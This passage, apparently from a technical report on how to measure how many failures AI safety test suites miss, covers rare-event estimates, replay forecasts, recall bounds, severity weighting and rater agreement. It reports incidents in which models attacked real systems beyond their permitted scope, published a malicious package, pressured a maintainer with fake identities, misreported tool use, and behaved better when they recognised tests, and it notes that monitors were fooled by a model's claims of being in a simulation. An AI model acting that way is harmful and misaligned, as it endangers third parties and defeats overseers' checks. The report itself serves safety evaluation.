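| Subset simulation | Answers only | Severity rises in steps, and the search reaches every important region | Estimate for the chosen prompts |
| Extreme-value forecasting | A failure probability for each test query | The trend among the riskiest queries continues, and users' queries resemble the test queries | Extrapolation |

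Ray and Thakkar stress the difference between an estimate and a certified interval. An estimated rate of 3 in 1,000 doesn't show how confident anyone can be that the true rate exceeds 1 in 1,000, and an estimate of 1 in 10 million doesn't rule out a true rate of 1 in 1 million.

A developer can check an estimator on failures common enough to measure by plain sampling. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, 100,000 plain runs will contain about 100 failures, which is enough to reveal a 50% error in the estimate. Doing well on this check makes the estimates more credible for deciding which failures to investigate first, or whether a known failure is rarer in a new version of the model. It doesn't prove that the estimator works at one in a million, because rarer failures may arise in different ways. A public claim that a severe failure occurs less than once in a million runs needs a guaranteed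 bound, and the developer should state what evidence besides testing supports the claim.

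## What deployment records show about missed failures

Once a model is in use, it has far more conversations than any test can simulate, and some contain failures the suite missed. Developers can sample their logs at random to look for these failures and estimate how often they occur. They also learn of individual incidents from their own monitoring or from the people affected. Developers can't calculate a miss rate from a single incident, but enough confirmed misses put an upper limit on recall.

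### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way for OpenAI to forecast how often a new model will fail after release. The developer takes a random sample of real conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. AI graders label the replies, and the share that contain a given type of failure is the forecast rate for that failure. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the team compares the two rates.

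The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT‑5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, such as hateful content and lying about what a tool returned.

Replaying real conversations also makes models less likely to recognise a test, which happens often in most suites and may make them behave better. A detector based on GPT‑5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of conventional tests.

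The main forecasts were for GPT‑5.4. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the method and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production outcomes.

### How well the forecasts did

OpenAI's usual evidence on disallowed content comes from difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the replay predicted whether a failure would become more or less common in a new model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the replay got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

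This evidence is limited because only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT‑5.4, and the other nine are retrospective. All five cases in which the methods disagreed also concern extremism or violent wrongdoing. For extremism, the difficult prompts had produced no unsafe answers from any of the models, so they could not predict a change in either direction. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

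The replay did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumed that each failure would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. The team scored each forecast by how likely it made the observed counts. The replay scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The p-value had been 0.20 before the team corrected one of the previous model's rates from 74 to 268 per 100,000.

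The table shows some of the GPT‑5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replay was most useful when a rate changed a lot. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 kinds of failure whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and for three of the other nine. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

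The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The replay predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The 12-out-of-13 comparison excludes this error because it covers only disallowed content.

To find the cause of such errors, OpenAI replayed GPT‑5.4's own conversations with GPT‑5.4. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts.

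A forecast can match the outcome even when the graders miss some failures. The same graders produce both numbers, so a failure they always overlook will be missing from both.

### The rarest new failure an audit can rule out

The 20 tracked kinds are the failures OpenAI already knew about. To look for others, the team ran an automated audit on about 700,000 real conversations with GPT‑5.4 and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. This result can only rule out new failures common enough for the audit to detect.

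Williams and colleagues assume that the audit will find any new type of failure that appears at least ten times in the sample. They also assume that there are at most ten new types, and accept a 5% risk of overlooking any type above the threshold. Divided among ten types, that leaves a risk of 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the rate *θ* at which a failure would appear nine times or fewer in *N* conversations with a probability of 0.5%:

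Σ (from *k* = 0 to 9) C(*N*, *k*) *θ*^*k* (1 − *θ*)^(*N* − *k*) = 0.05/10

For a rare failure in a large sample, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences, *Nθ*. It is 0.5% when *Nθ* is about 20, so with *N* at 700,000, the threshold for *θ* is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

A failure just below the threshold can still affect many people. If a service gives 100 million replies a day, such a failure would occur almost 2,900 times a day.

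Some of the assumptions matter more than others, as the table shows.

| Assumption changed | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 |
| Up to 100 new types, not ten | 3.4 |
| One occurrence is enough for the audit to find a type | 0.8 |
| The audit recognises half of the occurrences and needs ten | 5.7 |
| The audit recognises a tenth of the occurrences and needs ten | 29 |

The limit of ten new types hardly affects the result. The assumption of perfect recall matters most, because if the audit can't detect a type of failure, it will miss it no matter how many conversations it covers.

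The evidence for perfect recall comes from one behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT‑5.1. The team found that its audit would have caught this behaviour in a replay before release. But the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it. By the exact method used for human-found failures, one success in one trial shows only that the audit finds at least 5% of such types, with 95% confidence. Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence". A developer could get more evidence by planting failures in the logs at known rates and counting how many types the audit finds.

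The threshold also applies only to conversations like those in the sample, which excluded business accounts, software that calls the model directly, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

A threshold for auditing real conversations doesn't apply to auditing replayed ones. GPT‑5.4's calculator hacking occurred 35 times per 100,000 replies in production, well above the threshold of 2.9, but the forecast from the replay was only 1.7. If the behaviour had been new, an audit of 700,000 replayed conversations could easily have missed it.

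OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and that it complements red-teaming rather than replacing it. Measuring rarer failures requires the rare-event methods described earlier.

The main study also replays only one reply per conversation, while some of the worst known failures developed while a model worked on its own for many hours. OpenAI has begun to replay longer coding sessions, with another model simulating the tools. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, an AI detector could no longer tell the replays from real sessions.

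### Incidents in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a secret piece of data in a simulated network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

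These incidents happened in tests rather than ordinary use, but they count as deployment evidence here because they are real failures that earlier safety tests had not predicted. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released models.

Anthropic's search for the incidents shows how a scan can miss failures. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The agents had overlooked a set of transcripts from exercises in which Claude also had access. Anthropic discovered that set in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident in it.

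Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider scan found all four incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. If the four are a random sample of all such incidents, the scan's recall is at least 47%, with 95% confidence. They probably aren't, because Anthropic already knew about them when it began the wider scan, and incidents that two searches find may be easier to find than others. A random check of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage passed would also leave recall uncertain. If reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing, the 95% upper bound would be one incident in 1,000 transcripts, or 472,000 incidents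 in total.

### Why the tests gave no warning

Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, two independent runs of the exercise would have revealed the failure 96% of the time. Running the old scenarios more times or estimating rare events better might not have helped, because the suite lacked the situation that provoked the failure.

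Even a test suite that included the right scenario could have missed the failure at the judging stage. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning after the fact for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents Anthropic tested but would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led them to judge that no real harm was occurring.

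Whether the old suite missed the failure also depends on the matching rule. Anthropic's earlier tests found milder recklessness and biased reasoning, including a model that searched for users' login details and another that reasoned its way into price-fixing. Under a loose rule, these count as the same failure, so the suite found it but underestimated how severe it could become. Under a strict rule that requires an attack on a real third party, the suite missed it.

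The description of a case can also change. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it. A developer that classified the incidents in July might not have counted them as misses by an alignment suite.

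### The UK AI Security Institute incident

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without being instructed to. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT‑5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

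The internet access was deliberate, unlike in Anthropic's exercises. AISI writes that the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". Anthropic's admission about its own tests covers only its four incidents, not this one. The missing scenario may still partly explain both Anthropic's incidents and this one, because faulty instructions ruled out every permitted solution in some of AISI's runs. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

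AISI discovered the attack partly by luck. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI had no monitor on the exercise itself, so an agent that attacked over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

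Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined which tests could have revealed the problem in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They resumed the worst run just before the attack, with another model imitating the internet, and edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Even with 16 such additions, the model attacked every time. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where they answered the question correctly, so a test suite that relied on questions would have passed all six.

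AISI has also built a new test of 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT‑6 Astra, tested before its release, attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

A model may behave well on a test like this only when it recognises the simulation, so a falling failure rate can mean that the model has become safer or that the suite's recall has dropped. Newer Claude models attacked less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a technology news report, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of such recognition in Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked in the resumed run.

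### What a case report proves

A confirmed incident proves that the model can fail in a certain way. If the test suite had not reported that failure, the incident also proves that the suite missed it, and comparing the incident with the suite's scenarios can show what they lacked. One such miss is enough to refute a claim that the suite finds every failure of that kind.

Deployment records can't show what share of failures a test suite misses, because they rarely include the failures it catches, which developers usually fix before release. Suppose one model has 1,000 failures before testing and its suite finds 990, while another has 100 and its suite finds 90. If the developers fix everything the suites find, ten failures reach users in each case, although the first suite's recall is 99% and the second's is 90%.

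Recorded incidents are also a biased sample of the failures that tests miss. People notice a deleted database or a malicious package sooner than slightly wrong advice, so these incidents will tend to be visible and severe.

Several incidents can have one cause, so counting them can be misleading. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 10% to 36%. That interval is too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The interval also measures only how often one model failed in one exercise, so it can't be used to estimate how often a test suite would catch such failures.

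### How confirmed misses cap recall

Incidents and user reports can give an upper limit on recall, but not an estimate of it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, derives such a limit for social networks that remove harmful posts automatically. A post is a confirmed miss if the system left it up, a user reported it, and the platform then removed it under the same rules.

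Let *T* be the number of true detections and *C* the number of confirmed misses in the same population. The real number of misses is at least *C*, so

recall ≤ *T*/(*T* + *C*)

The limit holds however few people report failures and whichever failures they report, although, according to the paper, this selection makes it looser. Another confirmed miss can only lower the limit.

In Part A of the invented example, the suite finds 81 real failures and misses nine that the experts found, so its recall over all failures is at most 81/90, or 90%. Suppose users then report 15 more distinct failures, and experts confirm that the model had them when the suite ran. That makes 24 confirmed misses, so recall is at most 81/105, or 77%.

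This limit is below the 85% recall measured on the human list. The 105 known failures also exceed the total of 95 estimated from the overlap between the suite and the experts, and even the upper end of that estimate's interval, 101. Both searches missed the 15 new failures. An odds ratio of 2 would leave only 11 such failures, so the odds ratio must be above 2. User reports can therefore show that the independence assumption was wrong, which the two lists alone could not.

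The limit can also be far too high to use as an estimate of recall. In Part B, experts found two failures among the passed runs, which means recall was at most 98%, but the estimate from the random sample was 71%.

#### Counting detections and misses

Understating *T* makes the limit too low to be valid. Suppose a developer uses the suite's judge to monitor live sessions. The judge flags 500 sessions, and reviewers read 350 of them and confirm 300 failures. Users' reports lead to 60 confirmed misses. The 150 unread flags could all be real failures, so *T* could be as high as 450, and the correct limit is 450/510, or 88%. Using only the 300 confirmed failures would give 300/360, or 83%, which is too low.

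Estimating precision from a sample of flags can cause the same error. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of 100 removals, all correct, and five confirmed misses. If an audit happens to estimate precision at 95%, the calculated upper limit on recall is 95/(95 + 5), or 95%, which is below the true recall of 100/105, or 95.2%. They therefore use the upper confidence bound on precision or treat every removal as correct. With a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, treating every removal as correct gives an upper limit on recall of 87.7% without any audit.

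*T* also has to cover every way the system detects failures. If a platform removes some harmful posts through a separate filter and leaves them out of *T*, the limit on the whole platform's recall will be too low.

Some confirmed misses may be mistakes, for example if the platform's rules changed between the two decisions. If at most a share *δ* of them are wrong, the limit becomes

recall ≤ *T*/(*T* + (1 − *δ*)*C*)

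In the monitoring example, allowing for 10% of the 60 misses to be wrong raises the upper limit on recall from 88% to 89%. A developer that doesn't know *δ* can report how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Here, the misses contradict a claimed recall of 90% only if at least 51 of them are real, which means fewer than a sixth are wrong.

The counts of found and missed failures must use the same unit. Anthropic's first scan found three incidents and missed one, so its recall is at most 75% when counted by incidents. One of the three incidents consisted of four runs. If the scan caught all four, it found six runs and missed one, so its recall is at most 86% when counted by runs. Both figures apply only to the transcripts in Anthropic's records. Estimating the method's recall on future transcripts would also require a statistical model.

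For the same reason, a developer can't combine a suite's detections in 10,000 test runs with misses reported from millions of live sessions. The developer can either run the judge on the live sessions and count detections and misses there, or count distinct failures of the same model, as in Part A.

#### When nobody reports a miss

With no confirmed misses, the upper limit on recall is 100%, so recall remains unknown. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting this result as "no contradiction detected" and using a separate category for checks that had little chance of finding anything. For example, if users never see what an agent does in the background, they can't report its failures there, so the absence of reports is uninformative. The developer should set the boundary between the two categories before looking at the data.

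Using AI to review the reports can also hide misses. If the reviewing model overlooks the same kinds of failures as the suite's judge, it will reject valid reports of them, and the limit will stay high. Having people re-examine a random sample of rejected reports would show how often this happens.

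## Weighting recall by severity

The recall figures so far count every failure equally, whether an agent deletes a customer's database or flatters a user too much. In Part A of the invented example, the suite finds 89% of the minor failures, 83% of the serious ones and 67% of the critical ones. Its overall recall of 85% is close to the figure for minor failures because they make up 36 of the 60 listed failures. Severity-weighted recall gives worse failures more weight.

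### How weights change the result

Severity-weighted recall is the total weight of the failures found, divided by the total weight of all failures on the list. If failure *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *dᵢ* is 1 when the suite finds it and 0 when it doesn't, the formula is

Σ *wᵢdᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Suppose a minor failure has a weight of 1, a serious one 3 and a critical one 9. The whole list then weighs 36 + 54 + 54 = 144, and the failures found weigh 32 + 45 + 36 = 113, so weighted recall is 113/144, or 78%. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, weighted recall is 582/816, or 71%.

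Unequal weights also make the result less certain, because fewer failures determine it. The effective sample size is roughly

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

| Weights (minor, serious, critical) | Weighted recall | Share of the weight in critical failures | Effective sample size | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 85% | 10% | 60 | 74% to 92% |
| 1, 3, 9 | 78% | 38% | 30 | 61% to 89% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 71% | 74% | 11 | 42% to 90% |

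With the steepest weights, the six critical failures account for almost three quarters of the weight and about 98% of the sampling variance. The weighted recall is then mostly an indirect measure of the suite's recall on critical failures, which is 4 of 6, with an exact 95% interval of 22% to 96%.

Weighting recall by severity changes nothing if the suite finds the same share of failures at every severity level. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar result for error rates. It gave questions about building rules a weight of 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. The weights changed the error rate by about 4%, out of a possible change of about 17%. In 87 of 95 test runs, the 95% interval for the change included zero.

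A developer can also report how often the suite misses failures separately from how severe the missed ones are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the frequency and severity of AI agents' violations in this way. It averages severity over violations only, so tasks without a violation don't lower the figure, and multiplies that average by the share of tasks with a violation to get overall risk. In Part A, with weights of 1, 3 and 9, the nine missed failures have an average weight of 3.44, compared with 2.4 for the whole list. Multiplying the unweighted miss rate of 15% by 3.44/2.4 gives a weighted miss rate of 21.5%.

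### One number or one for each level

Missing a critical failure does more damage than missing a minor one, and a single weighted number reflects this. It also lets a developer rank several suites or track one over time. A developer choosing between two suites already has to weigh the severity of the failures they catch against the number they catch, and writing down the weights lets other people see how the developer did it.

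The main difficulty is that severity levels rank critical failures above serious ones and serious above minor, but don't determine how many minor failures are as bad as one critical failure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity. Of those, 14 gave a principled justification for their levels. The other 22 relied on the designers' judgement or a language model's ratings, or gave no reason. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents by their effects, whereas most earlier agent tests recorded only success or failure, but its scale is also ordinal.

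An average can also hide missed critical failures. If the suite found every minor and serious failure but only three of the six critical ones, its recall with weights of 1, 3 and 9 would rise from 78% to 81%.

The choice of weights can decide which of two suites looks better. Suppose one suite finds one more critical failure than the other but misses three more serious failures and two more minor ones. Its weighted recall is higher only if one critical failure has more weight than three serious failures and two minor ones combined.

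| | Existing suite | Rival suite |
|---|---|---|
| Critical failures found (of 6) | 4 | 5 |
| Serious failures found (of 18) | 15 | 12 |
| Minor failures found (of 36) | 32 | 30 |
| Recall, weights 1, 1, 1 | 85% | 78% |
| Recall, weights 1, 3, 9 | 78% | 77% |
| Recall, weights 1, 10, 100 | 71% | 80% |

If each severity level is weighted by the same multiple of the level below it, the ranking reverses once that multiple exceeds about 3.6. No statistical test can settle whether one critical failure matters more than three serious and two minor ones. The evidence is also weak, because the rival's lead under the steepest weights depends on a single critical failure.

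Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. One suite does at least as well as another under any weights that rise with severity if it finds at least as many critical failures, at least as many critical and serious failures combined, and at least as many failures overall. Here the existing suite finds more critical and serious failures combined and more failures overall, but not more critical failures.

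Changing the weight of major errors has shifted rankings in real data. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) compared AI systems with 26 human outputs at interpreting speeches between English and Chinese. On one text, a system beat 17 human outputs when a major error counted as three minor ones, 11 when it counted as ten, and 10 when only major errors counted. On the other three texts, the system's position moved by at most three places.

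### Where the weights come from

Some researchers choose weights that keep rankings stable. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on medical consultations, using 4,249 possible actions that physicians rated for benefit and harm. They weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24 when calculating what share of the appropriate actions a system recommended. They tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which small changes barely altered the ranking of systems. Applied to Part A, these weights give a recall of 77% and an effective sample size of about 23.

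Translation researchers have used a similar approach. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5, which best balanced stable rankings against the ability to tell systems apart. It dropped the "critical" level because the line between major and critical was too subjective. A safety developer can't drop that level, since critical failures are the main reason for testing. The approach also doesn't always produce stable rankings. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights over 1,000 repeats. The average rank correlation was 0.27 for weights of 1, 5 and 10, and about 0.05 for the other three sets.

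Even perfectly stable rankings would not show that the weights match the harm. Weights are better based on evidence about consequences, which US hospitals have. *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025), from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), combines ten kinds of hospital complication into one score. Each complication's harm weight is the extra probability of the outcomes that follow it, estimated from insurance claims, multiplied by how bad those outcomes are for patients. The weights run from 0.057 for bleeding after surgery to 0.358 for kidney injury that requires dialysis. *Incorporating harms into the weighting of the revised Agency for Healthcare Research* (Zrelak, Utter and McDonald, 2022) describes the switch to this method from weights based only on frequency.

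AI developers have no comparable record of consequences, but they can ask experts the same questions separately: what could this failure lead to, how likely is that, and how bad would it be? Yu and colleagues used expert judgement to convert four levels of need in adolescent mental health into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. If minor, serious and critical failures were weighted 0.1, 0.4 and 1, recall in Part A would be 79%.

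Frequency needs its own weight. AHRQ multiplies each harm weight by a volume weight, so the kidney injury has the highest harm weight but accounts for only 5% of the composite because it is rare. A developer could likewise multiply each failure's harm weight by how often users meet it. But some severity scales already include likelihood. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades answers on four levels that combine the severity of the content with the chance of real harm, and reports results by level. Multiplying these grades by the chance of harm would count it twice.

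### Whether a few failures hold most of the harm

If severity is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few failures cause most of the harm, even a weight of 100 may be too low for the worst ones. Yu and colleagues, for example, put typical statutory damages for copyright infringement at about $32,000, and damages two standard deviations higher at about $2.9 million. If the amounts follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve, the largest 1% of awards account for nearly half of the money.

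Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, looked for such a pattern in the factual errors of 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 10,000 questions, and AI judges scored the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication) in steps of 0.5. Wang then fitted a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, in which *N* is the number of errors with a score of at least *m*:

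log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bm*

When *b* is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each additional point of severity. When *b* is smaller, errors decline more slowly with severity, so a larger share of them are severe. A non-exponential curve fitted best for 17 of the 21 models, but a pure power law, the classic heavy-tailed pattern, was not the best fit for any model. Because the scale stops at 4, Wang uses "heavy-tailed" only to mean that errors decline more slowly with severity than an exponential curve predicts.

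Counts of errors at each severity level are more informative than *b*, because *b* depends on the severity at which the fit starts. In Wang's main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both err on about 58.6% of questions, but their *b* values are 0.66 and 1.12, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors are more often severe. The published counts don't support this. Per million questions, both models make about 4,260 errors with a score of 3 or more, and DeepSeek makes fewer with a score of 2.5 or more (about 11,000, against 18,300). The *b* values differ so much because the fit starts at a different severity for each model. Starting both at 2.5 gives values of about 0.93 and 1.12, and chance could easily produce that gap because the fits use only about 44 and 73 errors. The starting point also determined whether larger models appeared to have heavier or lighter tails.

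A few errors could account for most of the harm, depending on how much worse each severity level is than the one below it. The counts don't measure this. The table divides Ministral-14B's errors into minor (scores below 2), serious (2 and 2.5) and critical (3 or more). Critical errors are 0.7% of the total.

| Weights (minor, serious, critical) | Share of total weight in critical errors |
|---|---|
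| 1, 1, 1 | 0.7% |
| 1, 3, 9 | 5% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 23% |
| 1, 100, 10,000 | 81% |

Even these shares are probably too high, because the judges exaggerated severity. In a pilot with 100 answers, a human rater agreed with only two of the judges' nine scores of 3 or more.

Wang's results give two reasons not to infer recall on critical failures from the more plentiful minor ones. First, minor and severe errors were often different in kind. Human raters classified 71% of the mildest errors as failures to retrieve a fact and none as fabrications, while 39% of the most severe were fabrications. Second, when Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. Wang studied factual errors by open models of moderate size, so safety failures in the strongest models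 may follow a different pattern.

A heavy tail would make weighted recall very unstable. Suppose one of the six critical failures in Part A should have a weight of 1,000 and the other five keep their weight of 100. Weighted recall would be 86% if the suite found that failure and 34% if it missed it. The effective sample size would be about 3. The list may also contain none of the very worst failures, and weighting can't correct for that.

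### Adding critical failures without distorting the total

The most useful way to improve the estimate of weighted recall is to test more critical failures. A developer can recruit specialists to look for them or plant them in copies of the model. If critical, serious and minor failures have weights of 100, 10 and 1, and recall at each level stays as observed, the most precise estimate from 60 failures would use about 47 critical, 11 serious and 2 minor ones. This mix would reduce the standard error from 14 percentage points to 6.

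Adding critical failures on purpose changes their share of the list, so the calculation needs sampling weights as well as harm weights. Sampling weights correct for how likely each failure was to enter the sample, which is a fact about the study, whereas harm weights express a value judgement about how bad each failure is. The earlier review of passed runs used sampling weights by counting each run that experts read as 20 runs.

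Suppose the developer adds 24 critical failures, for a total of 30, and the suite finds 20 of them. Critical failures are now five times as numerous as in the original campaign, so each needs a sampling weight of 1/5. With a harm weight of 100, its combined weight is 20, and weighted recall is

(20 × 20 + 15 × 10 + 32 × 1) / (30 × 20 + 18 × 10 + 36 × 1) = 582/816

The estimate is again 71%, but its standard error is about 7 points instead of 14. Using the harm weights alone would give 68%, because critical failures would count five times as much as they should. The interval for critical recall narrows to between 47% and 83%. If the added failures are planted, the developer should also report recall on them separately.

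### Setting the rules and reporting the result

The developer should set the weights before running the suite. Otherwise it can choose whichever of 85%, 78% and 71% looks best, and can defend any of them.

A separate minimum recall for critical failures prevents good results on minor failures from making up for missed critical ones. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) supports the principle behind such a rule. Its reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme against its developers, and recommended matching the rigour of the evidence to the severity of the possible harm, people's exposure to it and how well they could control it. DeepMind had not provided that analysis. The rule could require showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate on critical failures is below 10%, which takes at least 29 critical failures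 and no misses. Finding all six in Part A would have shown only that the miss rate was below 39%.

The developer should publish the counts for each severity level next to any weighted figure, along with the results under several sets of weights. Readers can then apply their own weights and see whether the conclusion changes. Wu and colleagues report the share of cases with potential for severe harm separately from their weighted score. That share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across AI systems, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

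Weighted recall also depends on the severity level experts assign to each failure. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, reclassifying one missed critical failure as serious raises recall from 71% to 80%, while reclassifying one missed serious failure as critical lowers it to 64%. Wu and colleagues counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians agreed, and otherwise moved it down a level. This rule guards against overstating severity, but in a safety suite it would reduce the weight of missed failures that some, but not all, experts consider critical.

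The developer can include this uncertainty in the interval by resampling. It draws 60 failures at random from the list, with replacement, and gives each one a severity level drawn at random from the ratings experts gave that failure. It then calculates weighted recall, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If findings come in groups, the developer should draw whole groups, as Wu and colleagues did with variants of the same medical case.

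Resampling can't make up for a shortage of critical failures, though. If the suite had found all six and nobody disputed their severity, every resample would have perfect critical recall. The exact interval for that level therefore still belongs in the report.

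## Agreement between automated and expert severity ratings

Severity-weighted recall uses the levels that experts assign, but a suite's judge usually rates the severity of each finding too. A developer may want to use the judge's ratings to decide which findings people read first, or to track critical failures between human campaigns. These uses are safe only if the judge rates failures much as experts do. The share of failures on which they agree is a poor test of this, because two raters who call almost everything minor will agree most of the time by chance.

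### Cohen's kappa

In Part A of the invented example, the experts and the suite both found 51 failures. Suppose the experts and the suite's judge, Judge X, rate them as follows.

| Experts' rating | Judge: minor | Judge: serious | Judge: critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 29 | 3 | 0 | 32 |
| Serious | 5 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| Critical | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 35 | 13 | 3 | 51 |

The automated and expert ratings match for 29 + 9 + 2 = 40 of the 51 failures, so the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, is 40/51, or 78%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the judge had assigned its 35 minor, 13 serious and 3 critical ratings at random, we would expect both ratings to be "minor" for (32/51) × (35/51), or 43%, of the failures. The same calculation gives 7.5% for "serious" and 0.5% for "critical", so the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, is 51%.

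A rater can therefore beat chance by at most 1 − *P*ₑ. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of that possible improvement which the raters achieve:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

Kappa here is (0.784 − 0.510)/(1 − 0.510), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Scott's pi, an older measure, differs only in assuming that one rater uses each level as often as the other does, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains. Scott's pi is also 0.56 for this table.

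### Giving credit for near misses

Kappa treats every disagreement alike, so calling a critical failure minor counts no more than calling it serious. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, makes larger disagreements cost more. Let *O* be the number of failures in each cell of the table, *E* the number expected by chance (the row total times the column total, divided by 51) and *d* the cost of that disagreement. Then

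*κ*(weighted) = 1 − Σ *dO* / Σ *dE*

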